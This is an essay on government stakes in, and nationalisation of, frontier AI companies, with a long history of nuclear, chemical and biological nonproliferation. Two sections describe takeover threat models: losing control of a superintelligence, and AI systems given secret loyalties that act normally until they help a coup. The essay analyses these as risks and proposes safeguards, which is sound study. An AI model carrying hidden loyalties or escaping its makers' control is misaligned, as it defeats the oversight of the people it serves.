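The Trump administration has already taken minority stakes in many companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that it has announced 43 deals, worth around $30 billion, for shares or for rights it may convert into shares later. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the administration paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chip maker Intel but got no seat on the board. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration also considered taking over Spirit Airlines, but the airline closed without a deal.

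No frontier AI developer is publicly known to have given the government shares. In July, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described one possible deal. TIME later asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said "I might". A source cited by CoinGape said Anthropic had not discussed the idea with his administration as of July.

Senator Bernie Sanders argues for a much larger public stake in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He proposes a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in stock, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "We're not buying it. We're getting it," and calls the plan unlikely to become law. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt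 the public, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Such a commission could presumably stop a company from training a dangerous model, which a holder of 5% could not.

However, a government that owns shares in a company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. OpenAI has sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth $70 billion. A safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $7 billion, or $70 billion if it owned half. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests keeping any stake in a separate public fund with capped or suspended voting rights, and giving the company no exemption from liability,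 competition or safety law. This would protect the regulator's independence fairly well, but a stake without votes would only give the public a share of the profits, not make the company's models safer.

A government can gain more control over a company through contracts and orders than through an ownership stake, even if the company stays entirely private. A military contract can determine what soldiers use a model for, which is what Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over, and an order can require a company to supply certain customers first. Officials may not need to put anything in writing. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes an imagined scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading lab and say their bosses would like to follow its progress, unofficially for now. Refusing would be unwise because export laws already give the government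 ways to punish a lab.

In a public-private partnership, the state and companies run a project together. The Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for AI in science, is a mild example. OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD are putting more than $1 billion into it, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). Private money is replacing public research budgets, and the companies keep their own models.

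In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much stronger partnership, in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than a project led by one country or by big technology companies. He expects costs to force most developers to stop building frontier models anyway. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a related project that several governments would share.

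Other proposals go further and call for a single national project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of AGI by about 2027 or 2028. He called the result "The Project" and thought it might formally be a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the state, but that the national security agencies would be in charge.

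In late October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the government to seize the AI companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says he doesn't want to copy France's nationalisations of the 1980s, which came with huge payments to industry. He argues that the owners hold a weapon of mass destruction and should get nothing for it.

### What the law would allow

Ackerman hopes to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that this could create a government monopoly without any change of ownership, if the government claimed so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that it is unclear whether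 this would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

The act is much less useful for confiscation. Its original version let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Presidents cannot create that power themselves. In 1952, President Truman ordered his government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will.

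Congress could nationalise AI companies by law, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Half of Anthropic alone would cost nearly $1 trillion at its November 2026 stock market valuation. Sanders avoids this cost by calling his measure a tax, which the companies would certainly challenge in court.

### What the public might gain

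Security is probably the best reason to bring frontier AI into government. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. RAND defines five levels of security, and Belfield notes that in 2024 no company had reached the third. At that level, a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

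But the government can help protect a company's weights without owning them, much as it sets security rules for private arms makers. And public ownership doesn't guarantee secrecy. The Manhattan Project had army guards and strict secrecy rules, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

A single project would also end the race between American companies. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from five mildly hostile teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to zero. But merging the companies would achieve little if the two teams were the United States and China and each thought the other's victory as bad as a disaster, because the chance of disaster would then be 50%.

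A profit-seeking company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost much more. A public project belongs to the people who would suffer the catastrophe, but officials make the decisions, and they don't personally pay for the damage any more than executives do. Officials can also be in a hurry for reasons other than money. NASA had no shareholders, but it launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings from engineers at the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets.

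Supporters also argue that decisions this important need a public mandate, and that voters can replace a president but not the head of Google. This is a good argument for public authority over AI, but it is weaker for a secret project, because voters can't judge a project they don't know about. A president elected because of food prices could also claim a mandate to build superintelligence, even though voters had not based their choice on that issue.

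Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with the present light-touch approach. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under the present approach, mainly because fewer people would get dangerous models. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both, and they think a national project would raise the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who want the world to prepare for a halt in frontier AI. The one benefit they find comes from limiting how many people have dangerous models, which a government could also do with private companies.

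### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project with several in terms of racing, security and the concentration of power. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Merging the American projects would pool their computing power, which could increase America's lead over China. A larger lead might make the race less dangerous, because the leader could slow down at the crucial moment to work on safety without being overtaken. But China might respond by merging its own projects. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and politicians who had created it to beat China might find it hard to let it pause.

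The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on each, but it would be a more valuable target, so thieves would try harder and perhaps start earlier. Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more to keep model weights away from minor thieves than from China, which has the resources and motivation to attack either way.

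A single government project would almost certainly make power more concentrated. Rival developers compete to sell good models widely and cheaply, and each has the expertise and incentive to expose the others' misconduct. A single project would have no such rivals and could keep its best models to itself. The White House would also work more closely with one project than it could with several companies.

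Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is probably harmful on balance, because the concentration of power outweighs the uncertain gains. Its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. It would change its mind if, for example, only a single project could achieve good enough security, or if China could not speed up much in response.

Rising training costs lead to fewer developers, but not necessarily to only one. Some people think these costs make a single project inevitable, but Forethought argues that a second developer can still make money if revenues are more than twice the cost of training. If a frontier model cost $100 billion to train and the market was worth $300 billion, two companies could split the market and each make a $50 billion profit.

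Forethought suggests preventing a leading project from dominating everyone else by requiring it to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This might work, but it would give more people access to powerful models, which nonproliferation is meant to prevent. A compromise would limit a central project to initial training and safety tests, and require it to share near-frontier models with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

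### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for a national race to superintelligence should oppose the race. Advocates assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

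The earliest risk is war, which could break out before anyone finishes the system. To provide a decisive advantage, the system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. The rival might target data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. American statements give rivals reason to worry. Amodei, for instance, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

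If the project survived, its builders might lose control of the system. Gradual improvement in the system would let other states keep up, so only a very fast leap would give one state a decisive advantage. But a fast leap would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. A system able to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

Even a system that obeyed its makers would give them enormous power at home. A race would make this worse because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret.

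A state has to overcome all three dangers to win. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, it would have only about a 51% chance of getting past them all. Katzke and Futerman don't give such figures, but this combined risk is why they think a state should prefer mutual restraint to a race, even one it might win.

They call this a trust dilemma. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and show how good each outcome is for the United States.

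| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better if p is above one half. This is why Katzke and Futerman want inspections that let each state check what the other is doing. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the United States would do better by racing no matter what China did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone would not solve it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use their own mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

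The argument is persuasive against people who want to race because they think superintelligence will win wars outright. It has less force if AI spreads gradually through the economy and gives nobody a decisive advantage, though there would then be less reason to race too. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but in 2026 frontier companies were training their models for paying customers.

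It is also an argument against racing rather than against public ownership itself. A government could own its AI industry to slow it down, and private companies can race too. China might be just as alarmed by an American company on the verge of superintelligence, particularly if Beijing expected Washington to take over the result. But a government that started its project to beat China would have difficulty showing Beijing that it had stopped racing.

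### Who could refuse an order?

Katzke and Futerman's model treats each state as a single actor with one set of interests. But a ruler who would gain lasting power from superintelligence may prefer winning the race even if citizens would be better off with restraint.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A president who ordered the army to cancel an election would need thousands of officers, police and officials to cooperate, and many might refuse.

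Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help. They describe three ways it might happen:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally instead of obeying the law.
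- Someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the moment came to help that person. If AI then built the next generation of AI, the loyalty might pass to the new systems.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it against opponents who have nothing comparable.

A single government project makes all of these easier. The head of government already commands the army and could order the project to serve him. No rival developer would have a model of similar quality or experts able to look for hidden loyalties. There would also be no outside supplier to refuse. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because it was a separate company. The head of a government laboratory who refused would probably be replaced by someone who obeyed.

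Under private control, an executive could likewise replace the colleagues who might object, and would have another route to power if the army bought the company's models. A secret loyalty in those models could give the company influence over weapons it didn't own, and the army could not easily detect that loyalty by inspecting the models' weights.

A company trying to seize power would have to defeat or infiltrate the state, because it has no army, police force or right to give orders to citizens. A president could start with all of these and appear to be acting legally. This makes a government takeover of AI more dangerous than one company's ownership, as long as other companies and the state can still stop that company. If one company got so far ahead that nobody could check it, most of this difference would disappear. Private ownership also protects the public less if the president can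 force companies to supply whatever he wants.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest precautions that don't depend on who owns the AI. Developers could train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and let outside experts check them for hidden loyalties. Several groups could share access to the most powerful abilities, so that no group could use them alone. These measures would be easier to maintain with several developers, because each would have a reason to report the others' violations.

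### What earlier government projects did

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every form of public ownership described here. He calls full government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He argues that companies in a market find out which ideas work by trying them, while officials with a stake in AI would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He also cites the history of government control over communications technology. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

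That history partly supports him. The US government took over the country's telephones for a year from the summer of 1918, and charges rose. In *Unnatural Monopoly* (1994), Thierer argued that this episode helped AT&T strengthen its monopoly after the government returned its network. In much of Europe, state telephone monopolies lasted until the 1980s or later, and customers in some countries waited years for a line. But the Pentagon paid for the network that grew into the internet, and the US military still runs the GPS satellites that guide private cars and phones worldwide. Government control works better for innovation when officials build something others can use freely than when they ban competitors.

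Slow innovation isn't necessarily a drawback when a technology is dangerous. If a government laboratory took ten years to build a model that private companies would have built in three, scientists would have seven more years to work out how to control it. Thierer's history is evidence that state monopolies tend to be slow and expensive, but the record of government nuclear and biological programmes is more relevant to whether such monopolies are safe.

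That record includes some alarming accidents. A tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Soviet Union's Mayak plutonium plant in 1957 and contaminated a large area, and the authorities hid the cause for decades. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later found that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. In 2015 the Pentagon found that one of its laboratories had been sending live anthrax for about a decade to recipients who expected dead spores.

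Still, states have kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion, an impressive achievement even if luck played a part in North Carolina. No private nuclear arsenal exists for comparison, so we can't tell whether a company would have done better or worse.

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station owned by private utilities, offers a limited comparison. The accident was impossible to hide, investigators published what went wrong, and the industry set up its own inspectors. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the organisation responsible for the leak belonged to the same state that controlled the police and the newspapers. The United States had a milder version of this problem. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. An AI project that reported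 only to the president would have the same conflict of interest, and could classify the evidence of its mistakes.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether the government should centralise AI development. Instead, she asks what would reduce the risks if it did. She interviewed experts and proposes seven features:

- Technical staff would report dangerous abilities quickly to the project's leaders, and would have a protected way to dissent.
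- The project would stop when a model passed a defined level of risk. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and work would move to each new stage only after developers had made a positive case that it was safe.
- Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid new training runs.
- Internal auditors would check how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
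- A geopolitics division would follow other countries' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights, military threats or a power grab inside the project.
- Researchers would develop ways to verify international limits on AI, for example with controls that manufacturers build into chips.
- The project would set limits on what AI may do in AI research, and plan to use automated research for safety instead of only for greater capability.

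The proposals for reporting are the most detailed. Staff would report at regular intervals, each time effective compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. Urgent warnings could use something like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 for intelligence about immediate threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

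These features would help most against accidents and haste. A working pause rule, for example, might let engineers stop a bad launch. The features would help less against a president who wanted to misuse the project, because many of the warnings would go to him. The board is the best protection against such misuse because its powers would come from Congress, but it would need members whom the president could not easily dismiss and courts willing to enforce its decisions.

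Most of the seven would also work in a private company. A law could require Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to report dangerous abilities, pause at defined thresholds and let in independent auditors. A government that owned none of these companies would have less to lose by enforcing it.

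## How were nuclear, chemical and biological weapons kept from spreading?

In 1946 the US Congress took nuclear technology into public ownership by giving the government a monopoly on nuclear materials. Over the next 18 years it opened civilian uses to private companies but kept nuclear weapons under government control. Governments then negotiated rules about which countries could have nuclear weapons, and wrote different rules for chemical and biological weapons. Proposals to limit the spread of AI borrow from both the domestic and the international rules.

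### From state monopoly to private reactors

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the United States. This material was mainly plutonium and uranium enriched in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Private owners had to give theirs up and received just compensation. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, though companies could run these plants under contract. Researchers and hospitals could get fissionable material, but only in amounts too small for a weapon.

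The act also made a field of knowledge secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, unless the commission decided that publication was harmless. The definition applied no matter who had done the work, so even a physicist's self-funded ideas could be secret from the moment she had them. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for bombs or for making fissionable material, again with compensation.

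Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons less than its supporters hoped. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, America's wartime partner, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested its own in 1952. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had relied on unclassified sources and interviews, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

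The monopoly also hindered nuclear power. Reactors produce plutonium, so the 1946 rules made private reactors almost impossible. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under licences lasting up to 40 years. Companies had to meet safety standards and share technical information with the commission, which could take over a reactor in a war or national emergency. The government owned the fuel until 1964, when the U.S. Congress allowed licensed companies to own it too. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Lyndon Johnson (1964) said that requiring government ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry".

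| | Nuclear fuel | Power reactors | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Government property | In practice, government only | Private possession illegal |
| 1954 | Government property | Private, with a licence | Private possession illegal |
| 1964 | Private, with a licence | Private, with a licence | Private possession illegal |

The U.S. Code still forbids anyone inside or outside the country to develop, possess or use an atomic weapon without government authority, and sets a minimum sentence of 25 years. The 1954 act distinguished weapons from power stations by a device's principal purpose. That test works for a bomb, which has hardly any other use. Fuel is harder to classify, so the government kept licensing and inspecting fuel even after it stopped owning it.

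### The plan for international ownership

American law could not bind other countries. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written in March 1946 by a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed international control. Its first principle was that no nation should carry out intrinsically dangerous nuclear activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Nations could do other research and run the safer kinds of power reactor under licence from the authority.

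The advisers preferred ownership because they doubted that inspection alone would work. An inspector who finds a uranium mine in a country that may mine for peaceful purposes still has to work out what the ore is for. If only the authority may mine uranium, any national mine is a violation. That rule avoids arguments about intentions, but it requires states to hand over an industry they may think vital to their survival.

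The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) opened by telling delegates they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. Evatt's cable, *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, lists offences including illegal possession of an atomic bomb and seizure of the authority's plants. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

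Delegates applauded Baruch's plan, but many privately called its veto clause unrealistic, according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Walter Bedell Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled home the Soviet counter-proposal, which was to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones first. Only the United States had any, so it would have disarmed while relying on Soviet promises. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened itself to inspection while the United States kept its monopoly. Peter Kihss (1946) reported that the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because Moscow could block it in the Security Council.

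Dropping the veto clause might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Trager (2022) says in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the Soviet Union would not agree to strict monitoring and sanctions. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

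### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments gave up on international ownership and settled for inspecting national programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which they founded in 1957, both promotes nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made those checks compulsory for most of the world. Its main articles set out a trade between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them.

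- Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to give anyone nuclear weapons or to help other states make them.
- Article II commits every other member not to make or acquire them.
- Article III requires those other members to accept IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also bars members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear states unless safeguards apply.
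- Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and asks members to share the technology.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.
- Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.
- Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

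Article V of the NPT promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for projects such as digging canals, but now has no practical effect. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, although the UN's count still includes it.

The NPT let five states keep their nuclear advantage, whereas the Baruch Plan had asked the strongest state to surrender its own. According to Trager, a treaty this unequal could work because the states that may keep the weapon gain from being few, so they have a reason to police everyone else. Some of the other states accept the arrangement because an ally with nuclear weapons promises to defend them.

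### How inspectors look for missing material

A country under full safeguards tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare its records with what they find, measure samples, put seals on containers, and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These figures allow for waste during manufacture, but critics consider them too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

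The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets its targets for detecting missing nuclear material by how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. The target is one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium and a year for low-enriched uranium. For plutonium in spent reactor fuel, it is three months, because a country would have to extract the plutonium first.

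Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take random samples. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2.5 kg of uranium-235, and the operator secretly empties ten to get 25 kg, or one significant quantity. If the inspectors open 40 cans at random, they have an 80% chance of missing any given empty can. The chance of missing all ten is roughly 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%, so they have about an 89% chance of catching the theft.

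The operator could also take 5% from every can, which yields the same 25 kg and leaves no can empty. To catch this, inspectors have to measure the contents accurately. At a plant that processes plutonium in bulk, even accurate measurement may not be enough. If the plant handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals help compensate, but they can't remove the uncertainty.

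These safeguards cover material that a country has declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors throughout the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA understood the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. It then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. But countries can choose whether to sign it.

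Detecting a violation also doesn't necessarily end it. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA reported the country to the Security Council the following year. North Korea later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can only refer a violator to the council, where the five nuclear-weapon states still have the veto that Baruch wanted to set aside.

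### Sellers and private buyers

Exporters can refuse to supply what a bomb programme needs. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required countries that received American nuclear technology to guarantee that they would not use it for weapons or pass it on without permission. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes US arrangements with nearly 50 countries meant to prevent proliferation. The partner country gets fuel for its reactors and agrees not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium.

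The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Enriching natural uranium to 5%, a typical level for reactor fuel, takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90%, which is weapons-grade. This is why the restrictions apply to enrichment plants as well as bombs.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common rules on what to sell and to whom. The group now has 48 members, but its rules aren't legally binding. In 2008 it made an exception to allow nuclear trade with India, which had nuclear weapons and still hadn't joined the NPT.

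The NPT's promises also bind only states. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, partly through private workshops and trading companies in several countries. After the network came to light, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every country to pass laws barring non-state actors, which include companies as well as terrorists, from making, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also secure related materials and control their export.

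In 1946, Congress barred private parties from holding atomic weapons. The resolution extends that rule worldwide and binds even countries that never joined the treaties. But each government writes and enforces its own laws, and the committee that follows their progress has no inspectors and can't punish anyone.

### Chemical factories and biological laboratories

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so a ban has to cover private industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, outlaws the weapons for its 193 members, with no exception for great powers. An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects military sites and commercial factories.

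The treaty's rules are stricter for chemicals that are closer to being weapons. A country may keep no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes the nerve agent sarin, and only for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. Thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes, can be turned into mustard gas in one step. A plant that makes or uses more than a tonne of it in a year must declare it, and inspectors may visit if the amount exceeds ten tonnes. Companies can protect trade secrets unrelated to the inspection, which helped win the American chemical industry's support for the treaty.

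Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, in 2023. But the convention did not end chemical warfare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and later used chemical weapons again. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none is known to have done so, perhaps because the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

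The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectorate. Trager argues that powerful states worried less about cheating because they thought biological weapons less useful on the battlefield than chemical ones. Inspection would also be harder. Bacteria multiply, so there is no threshold quantity like the 8 kg used for plutonium, and a vaccine factory has much the same equipment as a weapons plant. Countries spent years negotiating inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence research.

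The Soviet Union, which had helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, violated it almost from the start. An organisation called Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Western governments became suspicious after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979, but they had little idea of the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

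Trager thinks the biological and chemical conventions probably reduced the influence of these weapons by making it shameful to work on them. Syria is the only state that has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on them couldn't admit it to colleagues. He concedes that nobody can be very sure what would have happened without the biological convention. Shame may well deter scientists in open societies, but it did not stop Biopreparat, which recruited in secret.

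Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, came closer to mass murder than most governments had expected of a private group. It bought chemicals through front companies and built its own sarin plant. In 1994 it killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had also tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but those attempts killed no one. Its anthrax came from a harmless vaccine strain.

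The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force at the time of these attacks, so they do not show that it failed. But OPCW inspectors visit factories that a country has declared, and a cult would not have declared its sarin plant. The police had a better chance, because they found traces of sarin's by-products near the cult's compound months before the Tokyo attack. However, Japan then had no law against making sarin. Resolution 1540 was meant to close this kind of gap. The failures with biological agents are more reassuring, since they suggest that money and ingredients were not enough without practical skill.

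### Nine nuclear powers instead of 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four then, and there are nine now: the five the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

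This is much better than most people expected in 1963, but the NPT doesn't account for the whole difference. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he wanted support for a nuclear test ban. Many countries that signed the NPT had no plans to build a bomb, so counting the members that stayed non-nuclear exaggerates the treaty's effect.

The cases in which a country changed its mind are better evidence, and they often involve American pressure. South Korea and Taiwan explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and both backed down when the United States threatened to reduce its support. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb but could rely on American protection. Argentina and Brazil stopped competing after they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, several years before either joined the NPT.

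American alliances therefore probably explain more of the restraint than the NPT does, although the two are hard to separate. The treaty gave the United States a legal standard to cite when it pressured an ally. Its inspections also gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were not building nuclear weapons. Without that assurance, a promise of American protection might not have been enough.

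Some critics in the debate Trager describes argue that the bargain's sharing of peaceful technology led some states to build weapons they would not otherwise have built. India's 1974 test fits this argument, but it isn't fair evidence against the NPT, because Canada had supplied the reactor years before the treaty existed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has clear drawbacks. It lets five states keep their nuclear weapons indefinitely, while every other member must prove that it has none. In exchange, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. They resisted any meaningful new steps at the treaty's 2026 review conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

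Preventing proliferation has also been a reason, or an excuse, for war. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 with the stated aim of removing weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the invaders later found no such programme and no stockpiles. The war killed well over 100,000 people. The invading governments had other motives too, but nonproliferation gave them an argument for attacking on suspicion.

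Governments deciding whether to give up a weapons programme can also see what happened to those that did. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons, but later invaded. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons and has not been invaded. Nuclear weapons may not fully explain any of these outcomes, but a nervous government could easily conclude that they do.

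### Iran and the treaty in 2026

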